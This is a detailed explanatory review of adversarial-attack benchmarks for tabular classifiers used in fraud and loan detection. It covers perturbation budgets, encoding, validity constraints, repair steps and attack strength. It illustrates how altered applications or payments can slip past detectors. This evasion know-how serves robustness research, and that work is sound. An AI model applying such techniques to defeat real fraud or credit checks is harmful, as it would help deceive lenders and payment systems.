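Some networks represent each category as a learned embedding, a list of numbers that they adjust during training. TabTransformer embeds categorical columns, and FT-Transformer embeds numerical columns too. Categories that affect the prediction in similar ways can end up close together, which seems to provide the natural distance that one-hot encoding lacks.

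Embedding distance is a poor way to limit the size of a change because it depends on the model. Retraining with another seed can move the categories' embeddings. The overall scale can also be arbitrary. If the next layer is linear, doubling every embedding and halving that layer's weights doubles all the distances but leaves the predictions unchanged. An attack at ε = 0.1 could then move only half as far relative to the distances between embeddings, even though the model behaves identically.

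A customer also can't submit an embedding. An attack may use gradients in the embedding space to find promising categories, but it has to end with a category that exists on the form. A fair comparison would also measure the change in the form's entries.

### How a small budget freezes categories

A common way to repair a one-hot block with fractional entries, such as (0.92, 0.08, 0.03), is to set the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. Zeng and colleagues do this so that a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

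Combined with a small $\ell_\infty$ budget, this repair prevents more than that. Start from (1, 0, 0) and let each entry move by at most ε. The first entry is then at least $1-\varepsilon$ and each of the others is at most $\varepsilon$. The first remains the largest whenever

$$1-\varepsilon > \varepsilon, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \varepsilon < 0.5.$$

At ε = 0.1, an attack can at best lower the original category's value from 1 to 0.9 and raise another's from 0 to 0.1. The repair therefore always returns the original category, here (1, 0, 0), however steep the gradient and however many categories there are.

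More steps don't help if each step enforces the budget around the original record and then repairs the block. Every step starts again from (1, 0, 0), so small movements never accumulate. The published equations and pseudocode of Zeng and colleagues apply the operations in this order, with ε = 0.1 and ten steps, so the category can't change in any block that the repair covers.

They don't mention this consequence, which restricts the attacker they describe. Their threat model lets the attacker alter some fields of a transaction, and if a categorical field is mutable, so are all its one-hot entries. But the budget and the repair together keep the category fixed, so a Visa can't become a Mastercard, even in part. Results obtained with this repair therefore measure what an attacker can do with the other columns.

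Raising ε above 0.5 would let the attack change categories, but it would also let every standardised number move by more than half a standard deviation. An experimenter could avoid this by setting separate budgets, such as one category change and ε = 0.1 for the numbers. With three categorical columns of five, four and three options, there are 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 possible single changes, so ten gradient runs would cover every case, one for each change and one with no category changed.

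### Whole numbers, blanks and computed columns

Rounding can likewise prevent an attack from changing a numerical column. Suppose the number of open accounts ranges from 0 to 90 with a standard deviation of 4. At ε = 0.1, min-max scaling permits a change of nine accounts and standardisation permits 0.4. Under standardisation, an applicant with eight accounts can reach 8.4, which rounds back to eight. If the standard deviation is 6, the attack can reach 8.6, which rounds up to nine, and the change of one account exceeds the budget of 0.6. It is safer to round only to whole numbers within the budget and to report the columns where the original value is the only one available.

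Imputation, which fills in missing values before training, can make an easy attack exceed the permitted change. He and colleagues fill numerical blanks with the column's median and categorical blanks with its most common value. Suppose the median income is $60,000. If an applicant who earns $20,000 leaves the box empty, the model receives an income of $60,000. That is a shift of 0.2 under min-max scaling and 1.33 under standardisation. Both exceed a budget of 0.1, although leaving a box empty takes no effort.

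Imputation can change the perturbation limit even for applicants who stated their income. If 30% of incomes are blank and the median is close to the mean, filling the blanks with the median cuts the standard deviation from $30,000 to about $25,100. The limit at ε = 0.1 then falls from $3,000 to about $2,510.

Computed columns raise the question of whether the budget should also cover values the attacker doesn't change directly. When the attack alters a loan, Zeng and colleagues recalculate the instalment from the repayment formula, but only after enforcing the budget, so the instalment can exceed it. Suppose loan amounts have a standard deviation of $8,000 and instalments one of $250. The attacker may raise the example loan from $10,000 to $10,800, which lifts the instalment from $332.14 to $358.71, or 0.106 standard deviations, slightly over the limit. Switching the original loan to a 60-month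 term instead would move the instalment by 0.44 standard deviations.

Zeng and colleagues' published procedure doesn't recheck the distance after the repair, whereas Simonetto and colleagues reject any final record that exceeds the budget. The same altered loan could therefore succeed in one benchmark and fail in the other. Leaving computed columns out of the distance seems more sensible, because the lender calculates them from the amount the applicant chooses.

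### The settings side by side

Applied to the example income column, the main benchmarks' published settings permit very different changes:

| Benchmark | Numbers | Categories | Distance and budget | Largest change to income alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularBench (Simonetto and colleagues) | scaler can depend on the network | one-hot on Lending Club | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $100,000 if min-max, $15,000 if standardised |
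| TabAttackBench (He and colleagues), FGSM, BIM and PGD | min-max | one-hot | $\ell_\infty$, 0.01 to 1 | $2,000 at 0.01, the full range at 1 |
| TabAttackBench, C&W and DeepFool | min-max | one-hot | smallest $\ell_2$ change, no cap | no limit |
| FraudBench (Zeng and colleagues) | standardised | one-hot | $\ell_\infty$, 0.1 | $3,000 |

A benchmark could remove most of this confusion by publishing, next to ε, the largest permitted change to each column in its original units. This would add one column to the dataset's documentation.

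### Pricing changes in money or effort

Kireev and colleagues would replace the distance with the attacker's costs. If $c_j$ is the price of changing column $j$ from $x_j$ to $x'_j$, and the prices simply add up, an attacker with $B$ dollars can afford any record for which

$$\sum_j c_j(x_j, x'_j) \le B.$$

If a forged payslip costs $150 and supports any income, and registering a sham business costs $80 and makes the applicant self-employed, an attacker with $200 can do either but not both. This is true whether the lender uses one-hot or ordinal encoding, and whether or not it standardises income, because the prices apply to changes on the application form rather than in the encoded record.

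Kireev and colleagues also consider attackers who weigh cost against gain. A fraudster might pay $100 to get a $2,000 payment past a detector, but wouldn't pay it for a $50 one. A fixed distance budget allows the same size of change for both payments. They tested their approach on three datasets of Twitter bots, payment fraud and credit applications.

The obvious weakness is that the price list relies on guesses. Prices for forged documents or stolen accounts vary by place and change over time, and an experimenter who guesses them wrong gets precise results for an unrealistic attacker. Adding up prices column by column can also overstate the attacker's total cost, since one forged payslip might support both a false income and a false job. Running the attack with several price lists would show whether the ranking of models depends on the guesses.

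Neither large benchmark uses a monetary budget. Zeng and colleagues call their budget a first-order stress test and suggest monetary budgets as future work. Simonetto and colleagues kept $\ell_2$ because nobody had compared the alternatives with one another or with human judgement. Their software could partly support prices. The genetic search and the final check accept any distance function, but the gradient attack would need a new way to move records back inside the budget.

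CaFA (Cost-aware Feasible Attack) alters a record with a version of PGD adapted to tables, then adjusts the result to satisfy constraints mined from the data. It tries to keep both the number of changed columns and the size of each change small. This measure of "cost" is a proxy for the attacker's effort and doesn't require a price for each change, but it treats a lie that costs nothing the same as an expensive forgery of the same size.

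*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses CaFA on Adult, a phishing dataset and a bank-marketing dataset, but still states the limit as an $\ell_\infty$ distance. The paper compares neural networks with kernel machines, which predict by measuring how similar a record is to each training record. It concludes from image and tabular experiments that kernel machines are more robust without special training. The common kernels it uses compute similarity from distance, so rescaling a column changes the model's predictions as well as the changes available to the attacker.

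Separating those two effects requires an experiment in which only the encoding or scaling varies, and none of these benchmarks includes one. The experimenter would define the permitted changes on the original form, for example an income within $3,000 of the truth and any employment type. They would train the same kind of model on one-hot and ordinal versions of the data, then search the same set of altered forms for successful attacks on each. Any difference in robust accuracy would come from the encoding's effect on the model or the search, not from a change in the size of the budget.

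## Which altered records count as valid

An altered loan record can stay well within the budget and still be impossible, for example because its instalment no longer matches the loan amount. Some benchmarks count such a record as a successful attack, some discard it and some correct it. In one experiment on Lending Club data, this choice changed the number of valid successful attacks from about four to more than 2,800.

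### Four types of constraint

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, designed a small language for writing constraints. A rule in this language can compare columns, do arithmetic with them, restrict a column to a list of values or refer to the record's original values. In their later paper on the Constrained Adaptive Attack, Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules into four types:

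| Type | What it fixes | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | columns the attacker can't change | the credit bureau's count of missed payments |
| Bounds | the lowest and highest value of a column | a loan between $1,000 and $40,000 |
| Type | whether a column is continuous, a whole number or a category | exactly one employment type |
| Relation | how columns depend on each other | the instalment formula |

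The 2021 paper lists 94 bounds for Lending Club, presumably a minimum and a maximum for each of the 47 encoded columns.

The instalment formula is the best-known of the relations. With instalment $I$, loan amount $L$, monthly rate $r$ and a term of $t$ months, a record satisfies it if

$$\left|\,I - \frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}\right| \le \tau .$$

The original loan has a gap of less than a cent. Changing the term to 60 months while keeping the same instalment raises the gap to $109.70. The tolerance $\tau$ must be above zero because lenders round instalments to the cent, so an exact check would reject genuine loans. TabularBench's software lets the user set a tolerance, and papers should report the one they used.

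### What the attacker can change

A valid record is one that could exist. Whether this particular attacker could produce it is a separate matter:

| Change to the application | Valid? | Could the applicant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow $10,800, instalment recalculated as $358.71 | yes | yes |
| Borrow $10,800, instalment still $332.14 | no | no |
| Remove two missed payments from the credit bureau's file | yes | no |

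Many real applicants have no missed payments, so the third record breaks no rule about loans. The only obstacle to producing it is that the applicant can't edit the bureau's file.

An attack program has to respect limits on what the attacker can change as well as limits on what data is valid, which is probably why immutability appears in the list of constraint types. But mixing the two makes results harder to interpret. In the botnet data, one kind of rule forbids the attacker from reducing the number of connections. Traffic with fewer connections is ordinary, so this rule only limits what the attacker can do. The same list includes a validity limit on the traffic itself, which caps packet size at 1,500 bytes.

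Computed columns don't quite fit either group. Applicants can't type in an instalment, but they change it whenever they ask for a different amount. If an experimenter freezes the instalment, rate and term, every change to the loan amount breaks the formula, so the attack can't alter a column that real applicants control. Recalculating the instalment after each change is safer.

### One attack, four treatments

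Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to measure how much the handling of constraints matters. For each dataset and seed, they trained one neural network with two hidden layers and attacked it in up to four ways:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules, and every altered record counts.
- **Filtered:** the attack is the same, but only records that pass a check afterwards count.
- **Repaired:** after each of the ten steps, the program corrects some of the broken rules.
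- **Repaired and frozen:** the program also blocks any change to immutable columns.

Everything else in the experiment stays the same. The four datasets are the anonymised card data, Lending Club loans, 590,540 online transactions from IEEE-CIS (3.5% fraudulent) and 1,296,675 simulated card payments from Sparkov (0.6% fraudulent). The test sets for the last three contain about 26,800 loans, 11,800 online transactions and 25,900 simulated payments.

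A "flip" is a record whose predicted class changes, and a valid flip also passes every check. The figures are averages over three seeds:

| Dataset | Treatment | PR-AUC, before → after | Valid records | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised cards | unconstrained | 0.683 → 0.598 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Anonymised cards | filtered | 0.683 → 0.598 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Lending Club | unconstrained | 0.308 → 0.105 | 0.1% | 3.7 |
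| Lending Club | filtered | 0.308 → 0.306 | 99.8% | 3.7 |
| Lending Club | repaired | 0.308 → 0.105 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 |
| Lending Club | repaired and frozen | 0.308 → 0.105 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | unconstrained | 0.433 → 0.075 | 0% | 0.0 |
| IEEE-CIS | filtered | 0.433 → 0.433 | 100% | 0.0 |
| IEEE-CIS | repaired | 0.433 → 0.079 | 45.3% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS | repaired and frozen | 0.433 → 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 |
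| Sparkov | unconstrained | 0.626 → 0.005 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sparkov | filtered | 0.626 → 0.626 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Sparkov | repaired | 0.626 → 0.440 | 100% | 17.0 |
| Sparkov | repaired and frozen | 0.626 → 0.501 | 100% | 13.0 |

On Lending Club, filtering leaves 11 valid flips across all three runs. The count is low because the attack changes the loan amount and the instalment independently, which rarely produces a valid loan. When the program recalculates the instalment at each step, the same budget yields thousands of valid flips, so the low count doesn't show that the network is hard to attack.

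PR-AUC doesn't show this difference. In three of the four Lending Club runs it is 0.105 and can't fall any further, because the minimum is about 0.11 when a fifth of loans default. On IEEE-CIS, PR-AUC is misleading for another reason, which is that the 0.079 for the repaired attack includes the 54.7% of records that are still invalid.

The anonymised card data serve as the control. The filter has no rules to apply to them, so the two scores should match, and they do. A difference would have meant that something other than the constraints was affecting the results. The control is fairly weak, though, because the attack flipped no predictions on these data and Zeng and colleagues did not run the repair on them. Validity is 100% only because there were no rules to break.

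### Why freezing columns has opposite effects

Freezing columns takes options away from the attacker, so it is odd that it raises the number of valid flips on Lending Club. The explanation becomes clearer if we split the count into two parts:

$$\text{valid flips} = \text{all flips} \times \text{share of flips that are valid}.$$

Zeng and colleagues report the valid flips and the share, and dividing one by the other gives the total:

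| Dataset | Treatment | All flips | Share valid | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | repaired | about 2,829 | 73.2% | 2,071.0 |
| Lending Club | repaired and frozen | 2,832 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | repaired | about 198 | 47.4% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS | repaired and frozen | 4 | 100% | 4.3 |

On Lending Club, freezing the columns that borrowers don't control barely changed how many records fooled the network, but it made more of those records valid. The repair recalculates the instalment but doesn't correct violations of other rules, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. An attack that can edit both columns will sometimes break that rule. Freezing prevents this because both columns come from the credit bureau. The attack could still fool the network by editing only the columns that borrowers control.

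Freezing also made every flip valid on IEEE-CIS, but it removed nearly all the flips. The repair on this dataset restores one-hot categories but doesn't correct negative amounts and counts. Many counts are probably already zero, so even a small downward step makes them negative. Freezing prevents this, but it also stops the attack from changing most of the columns the network relies on. The resulting PR-AUC of 0.412 is within one standard deviation (0.033) of the clean score.

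Zeng and colleagues explain the contrast by how much the columns an attacker can change overlap with those that drive the prediction. That explains the collapse on IEEE-CIS, but the increase on Lending Club comes from validity. They also call their list of mutable columns for IEEE-CIS conservative. A longer list could produce many more than 4.3 valid flips, so the choice of list matters as much as the choice of ε.

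On Sparkov, repairing only the categories undid about 70% of the fall in PR-AUC, so most of the damage came from impossible records, such as a payment split between two states. At this budget, the repair also prevents any real change of category, so the 17 valid flips may understate what a fraudster could do.

Zeng and colleagues also tested defences against the repaired and frozen attack. Adversarial training raised PR-AUC after the attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. Clipping numbers more than three standard deviations from the mean didn't help on any of the three datasets. This is unsurprising, since an attack that moves each number by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely creates an extreme value. Checking records against the rules would have stopped almost all of the unconstrained attacks on these datasets,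 but none of the repaired and frozen ones.

### When to repair

FraudBench doesn't include a run in which the program repairs each record only once, after the attack has finished. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the jump from 3.7 to 2,071.0 comes from repairing the records at all and how much comes from repairing them at every step.

Other experiments suggest that repairing records after an attack can undo it. Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD, then used a mathematical solver to look for a nearby record that satisfied the rules and the budget. On the botnet data, PGD fooled the network every time but produced no valid records. The solver made every record valid, but none of the corrected records fooled the network. On Lending Club, the solver found a valid record in only 2.43% of cases, and none of those records fooled the network either.

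The same paper's alternative, Constrained PGD, uses penalties. It adds up how far a record is from satisfying each rule and subtracts the total from the quantity the attack tries to increase. This succeeded on 9.85% of Lending Club records, while plain PGD succeeded on none. It still failed on every botnet record, which the paper attributes to 360 rules pulling the gradient in conflicting directions.

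CAPGD, the gradient part of the Constrained Adaptive Attack, combines penalties with a repair at every step. Simonetto and colleagues also tested it without the repair. This made the attack much weaker on Lending Club, where robust accuracy rose from 2.6% to 17.9% for VIME and from 6.3% to 30.4% for TabNet. Removing the repair made almost no difference on the phishing and intensive-care data. The repair only applies to rules that set one column equal to an expression, so it probably has little effect on datasets whose rules are mostly inequalities.

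FraudBench's attack is also called CAPGD, but its unconstrained and filtered runs enforce no rules during the attack. The 3.7 valid flips are therefore not what the published version of CAPGD would achieve.

### Whether a repaired record can exceed the budget

Because FraudBench repairs each record after enforcing the budget, a recalculated instalment can end up over the limit. The excess doesn't build up, because every step pulls the loan amount back to within ε of its original value. If the rate and term stay fixed, the largest possible change in the instalment, in standard deviations, is

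$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_L}{s_I}\,q, \qquad q=\frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1},$$

where $s_L$ and $s_I$ are the standard deviations of loan amounts and instalments, and $q$ is the monthly instalment per dollar borrowed. With the earlier illustrative values of $8,000 and $250, and ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Loan | $q$ | Largest change in instalment |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months at 1% a month | 0.0332 | 0.106 |
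| 60 months at 1% a month | 0.0222 | 0.071 |
| 36 months at 2% a month | 0.0392 | 0.126 |

So some loans slightly exceed the limit of 0.1 and others can't exceed it. In the run without freezing, the attack can also change the interest rate. Raising it from 12% to 12.5% a year, for example, takes the first loan from 0.106 to 0.117.

This is unlikely to explain the jump in valid flips. The unconstrained attack stays within the budget and already lowers PR-AUC to 0.105, so the repair seems to have made records valid that were misclassified anyway, rather than caused many more misclassifications. A final distance check, run with and without the instalment, would settle the question.

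Constrained PGD uses the opposite order, repairing the record and then enforcing the budget, which can undo the repair. For a loan of $10,800, the formula requires an instalment of $358.71, but the budget would cut it to $357.14. The record would then miss the formula by $1.57 and fail any strict check. Only the requirement enforced last is certain to hold, which is why the Constrained Adaptive Attack tests every finished record against both the rules and the budget. The 2024 paper prints the Constrained PGD formula with the two operations swapped, so anyone reimplementing the attack should consult the code.

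### Removing invalid records or restoring the originals

Zeng and colleagues write that filtering removes invalid records before they compute PR-AUC, but their results don't fit this description. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, essentially none of the altered records were valid, so filtering should have left almost nothing to score. Yet on both datasets, the filtered PR-AUC and its standard deviation match the clean values to three decimal places. We would expect this if the program had replaced each invalid record with the original.

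The Lending Club results also suggest that the program restored the original records instead of removing the invalid ones. About 0.1% of the altered loans were valid, or roughly 27 per test set. A PR-AUC computed on so few loans would vary widely between seeds, but the reported standard deviation is 0.003. The filtered set is also only 99.8% valid, whereas removing every invalid record would make it 100% valid. If the program restored the originals, the remaining 0.2% would be genuine loans that fail the benchmark's rules, perhaps because their recorded instalments don't quite match the formula. The published code could confirm this.

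The two methods can give very different scores. Suppose an attack alters 100 correctly classified applications and 60 of them fool the model, but only 6 of those 60 are valid. Of the other 40, 4 are valid. Removing the invalid records leaves 10, and the model classifies 4 of them correctly, so robust accuracy is 40%. Replacing the invalid records with their originals keeps all 100, and the model classifies 94 of them correctly, so robust accuracy is 94%.

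Restoring the original record when the altered one is invalid makes more sense for measuring robust accuracy, since an attacker whose form the lender rejects has failed. TabularBench does this openly, but the drawback is that any model looks robust against an attack that produces mostly invalid records. FraudBench's counts of valid flips are the same under either method, but if it did restore the originals, its model rankings after filtering are close to rankings on unaltered data.

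### What TabularBench's unconstrained scores measure

TabularBench also compares attacks that follow the rules with attacks that ignore them. Its authors conclude that, for models with standard training, robustness to one has no relation to robustness to the other. These are some of the results, in percent, for networks without adversarial training or synthetic data:

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, attack ignores rules | Robust accuracy, attack follows rules |
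|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | RLN | 94.4 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| Phishing addresses | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| Phishing addresses | STG | 93.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| Phishing addresses | VIME | 92.5 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| Phishing addresses | TabNet | 93.4 | 29.9 | 11.0 |
| Lending Club | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| Lending Club | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 53.6 |

On the phishing data, someone who tested only with the attack that ignores the rules would choose RLN, but STG would be the better choice because RLN drops to 10.8% against the other attack.

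In the table, the unconstrained attack breaks fewer predictions than the constrained one, probably because of how TabularBench scores them. TabularBench restores the original whenever an altered record is invalid, so the fourth column probably shows an unconstrained attack after filtering. Without the filter, a thorough unconstrained search should break at least as many predictions as a constrained one, since it can use every valid record and many invalid ones. On Lending Club, almost no altered records survive the filter, so the score is the clean accuracy.

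The published correlations support this reading. For Lending Club models with standard training, robust accuracy under the rule-following attack has a correlation of 0.15 with both clean accuracy and robust accuracy under the rule-ignoring attack. After adversarial training, both correlations are 0.76. In each case, comparing with robust accuracy under the rule-ignoring attack amounts to comparing with clean accuracy.

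"No relation" also doesn't hold for the intensive-care data, where the correlation is 0.62, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. It is safer to conclude that filtering the records from an attack that ignores the rules is an unreliable way to find robust models, and that on some datasets it adds no information beyond clean accuracy. Measuring how models respond to the invalid records would require the scores before filtering.

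### Who writes the rules

Researchers usually write the constraints themselves, from sources of varying quality. Some rules are true by definition, such as the rule that a hostname can't be longer than the web address containing it. For the malware data, Simonetto and colleagues took the immutable columns from Microsoft's description of the file format and inferred relations from example files. Their bounds for Lending Club are the most extreme values in the training data, so an applicant who earns one dollar more than anyone in the training set is invalid.

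An experimenter can detect a list of rules that is too strict by checking whether it rejects genuine records from outside the training set. A missing rule is harder to notice, because the impossible records it would have rejected look like successful attacks. In FraudBench, every Lending Club record satisfies the instalment formula after the repair, so the invalid flips must break some other rule. If the formula had been the only rule on the list, the repaired attack would have scored about 2,829 valid flips instead of 2,071.

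Adding rules can also make a model look safer than it is. Simonetto and colleagues added columns that record whether exactly one of two existing columns is at or above its average, retrained the models, and required altered records to keep the new columns consistent. The success rate of their genetic search fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the Lending Club network and from 100% to zero on the botnet network. They present this as a defence, but a lender would calculate the extra columns from the submitted form, so a real applicant would satisfy the new rules automatically. At least part of the drop may come from the search program's difficulty in satisfying the rules, and an attack that recalculated the columns might recover much of its success.

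Another option is to learn the rules from the data. *CaFA* (2025) mines denial constraints, which forbid particular combinations of values, such as more open accounts than total accounts. It then turns invalid records into valid ones using a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. In tests on three datasets, it produced more successful attacks with valid records, and made smaller changes, than PGD, Constrained PGD and the genetic search.

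Mining saves work and can find rules that an expert forgot, but gaps in the data can also lead it to produce false rules. Suppose one genuine loan in 10,000 has some unusual combination of values. A sample of 5,000 loans has a 61% chance of containing no such loan, and mining could then produce a rule that excludes the combination. With 100,000 loans, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Mining can also miss real rules. Denial constraints compare values with each other, so they can't express the instalment formula unless someone first adds a column containing the calculated instalment.

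An experimenter could rerun the evaluation, leaving out one doubtful rule at a time. If removing a mined rule changes the ranking of models, an expert should check that rule before anyone relies on the ranking.

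## Choosing attacks and giving them equal effort

Even when a benchmark fixes the data, budget and validity rules, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack might make the model misclassify more records. Simonetto and colleagues show how loose this bound can be by comparing three attacks on the same TabTransformer network, with the same phishing records, constraints and budget. The network is 93.6% accurate before any attack. Its accuracy is still 93.6% after LowProFool, but 91.9% after CPGD and 10.9% after CAPGD.

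Weak attacks have also led researchers to wrong conclusions about constraints. In earlier work, attacks succeeded at most 60% of the time when altered records had to obey logical rules mined from the data, and the researchers argued that such rules make models more robust. The gradient attack in *CaFA* succeeded 87.6% of the time under the same kind of rules.

### From gradient steps to a combined attack

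Most gradient attacks on tables started out as attacks on images. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, counts 13 such adaptations among 19 attacks. One of them is Constrained PGD (CPGD), which includes its penalties for broken rules in the quantity it tries to increase:

$$\mathcal{L}'(x) = \text{error}(x, y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x)$$

For a rule $a \le b$, the penalty is $\max(0, a-b)$, and for $a = b$ it is $|a-b|$. If the attack raises the example loan to $10,800 but leaves the instalment at $332.14, the penalty is 26.57. The formula gives every rule the same weight, so an error measured in dollars can far outweigh the classification error unless the experimenter rescales the penalty.

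CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive PGD) starts with a step of 2ε and adjusts it along the way. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint increased $\mathcal{L}'$. It also halves the step if the best value hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step didn't shrink there. Each move includes momentum, a share of the previous move:

$$x^{(k+1)} = R\Big(P\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)\Big)$$

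Here $z^{(k+1)}$ is the result of an ordinary gradient step, $P$ enforces the budget and $R$ repairs columns that a formula determines. The paper's main text has a misprint in the last term, so the pseudocode in its appendix is the version to follow when reimplementing the attack. CAPGD runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case one run gets stuck among invalid records.

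MOEVA (Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack) is a genetic algorithm, so it doesn't need gradients and also works on tree ensembles. It scores each altered version of a record separately on three objectives: fooling the model, staying close to the original and obeying the rules. The population can therefore include both a loan that fools the model but has the wrong instalment and a valid loan that doesn't fool it yet. Combining and mutating them in a later generation may produce a valid loan that fools the model. CPGD instead adds the objectives into one number and follows a single altered version of the record.

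The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) first runs CAPGD, a gradient attack, and then runs MOEVA, a search, on the records where CAPGD fails. CAA skips records that the model already misclassifies. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier version that also included CPGD.

### The 2024 comparison

Simonetto and colleagues compared these attacks on four datasets and five networks. They also ran BF*, a best-first search of the kind that Kireev and colleagues use. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, at a budget of 0.5:

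| Dataset | Network | Clean | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 93.2 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 93.2 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Lending Club | VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| Lending Club | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
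| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 73.1 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Botnet | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LowProFool, from Ballet and colleagues, is designed to favor changes to unimportant columns. It doesn't account for relations between columns, so it can produce invalid records, which count as failures in this comparison. Across all datasets and networks, it succeeded on three records and CPGD on 132. CAPGD succeeded on all of those and another 6,597.

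Neither CAPGD nor MOEVA is stronger in every setting. CAPGD reduced robust accuracy more in ten of the twenty settings and MOEVA in eight, with two ties. Counting only records on which the other two attacks failed, CAPGD succeeded on 477, MOEVA on 953 and BF* on only five. BF* did beat CAA in one setting, STG on Lending Club, by 0.6 points.

On botnet traffic, no gradient attack had any effect, but MOEVA succeeded on every record that TabNet had classified correctly. A benchmark with only gradient attacks would have ranked TabNet second among the five networks.

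These results made CAA a common choice. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAPGD and CAA because they subsumed the other attacks available at the time. But the comparison behind these results gave the attacks very unequal effort. LowProFool ran for 20,000 steps, CPGD for ten, and CAPGD for ten from each start. MOEVA ran for 100 generations, with 100 new versions in each.

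The short run may have crippled CPGD, whose step size shrinks on a fixed schedule. With $K$ iterations in total, the step at iteration $k$ is

$$\eta^{(k)} = \varepsilon \times 10^{-\left(1+\lfloor k/\lfloor K/7\rfloor\rfloor\right)}.$$

When $K$ is 10, $\lfloor K/7\rfloor$ is 1, so each step is a tenth of the one before. If the software scales each gradient to length 1, the whole path is at most $\varepsilon(0.1 + 0.01 + \dots) \approx 0.11\varepsilon$ long, so CPGD could use at most a ninth of its budget. With 1,000 iterations, it would take 142 steps of $0.1\varepsilon$ before the first reduction. But the schedule is probably not the whole explanation, since Simonetto and colleagues found in 2021 that extra iterations barely helped CPGD.

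### Which parts of CAPGD matter

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time and measures what changes. Simonetto and colleagues removed four parts of CAPGD in turn. Higher robust accuracy means that the attack got weaker:

| Dataset | Network | Full CAPGD | No repair | No start from original | No random start | No adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
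| Phishing | TabNet | 19.3 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 29.7 | 34.4 |
| Lending Club | TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| Lending Club | TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 10.2 | 10.1 | 20.7 | 17.5 | 42.3 |

Adaptive steps matter most on the phishing and intensive-care data. On Lending Club, their importance depends on the network, and for TabNet, repair and starting from the original record matter far more. On the botnet data, removing any component makes no difference because the full attack already fails.

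Removing a start also halves the number of gradient steps, from 20 to 10, so some of the loss in those columns may come from the reduced effort. A fairer test would give the remaining start 20 steps. The paper states that every component contributes, but it includes no test without momentum, so it gives no evidence that momentum does.

### When more search changes the ranking

To see whether CAA had done all it could, Simonetto and colleagues reran it with longer searches. Going from ten CAPGD steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Changing the number of MOEVA generations had much larger effects on some networks:

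| Dataset | Network | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Botnet | VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Botnet | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Phishing | VIME | 53.8 | 49.5 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
| Phishing | STG | 64.5 | 58.0 | 48.2 | 43.7 |
| Lending Club | TabTransformer | 10.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 10.5 |

RLN looks 53 points more robust than VIME on botnet traffic when the attack runs for 100 generations, but both are at or near zero after 1,000. TabularBench's scores, 94.1% for RLN and 40.8% for VIME, almost exactly match the results at 100 generations, so RLN's large lead in that benchmark shows only that the attack needs more generations to break it.

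Simonetto and colleagues had already shown the need for a longer search in 2021. They reported that MOEVA's success rate against a botnet network rose from 12.92% at 100 generations to 100% at 1,000, and they chose 1,000 for that dataset. The 2024 paper states that it follows the original papers' recommended settings, but it uses 100 generations.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients don't help an attacker even though the model is easy to fool. Suppose a lender's model rounds income to the nearest $5,000 and approves anyone at $55,000 or above. An applicant who earns $48,000 could claim $53,000, which rounds up to $55,000. But raising the income from $48,000 to $48,001 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack never changes the income.

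Very confident models can have the same effect. If $z$ is a two-class model's score in favour of the correct class, the slope of the usual training error with respect to $z$ has size

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}.$$

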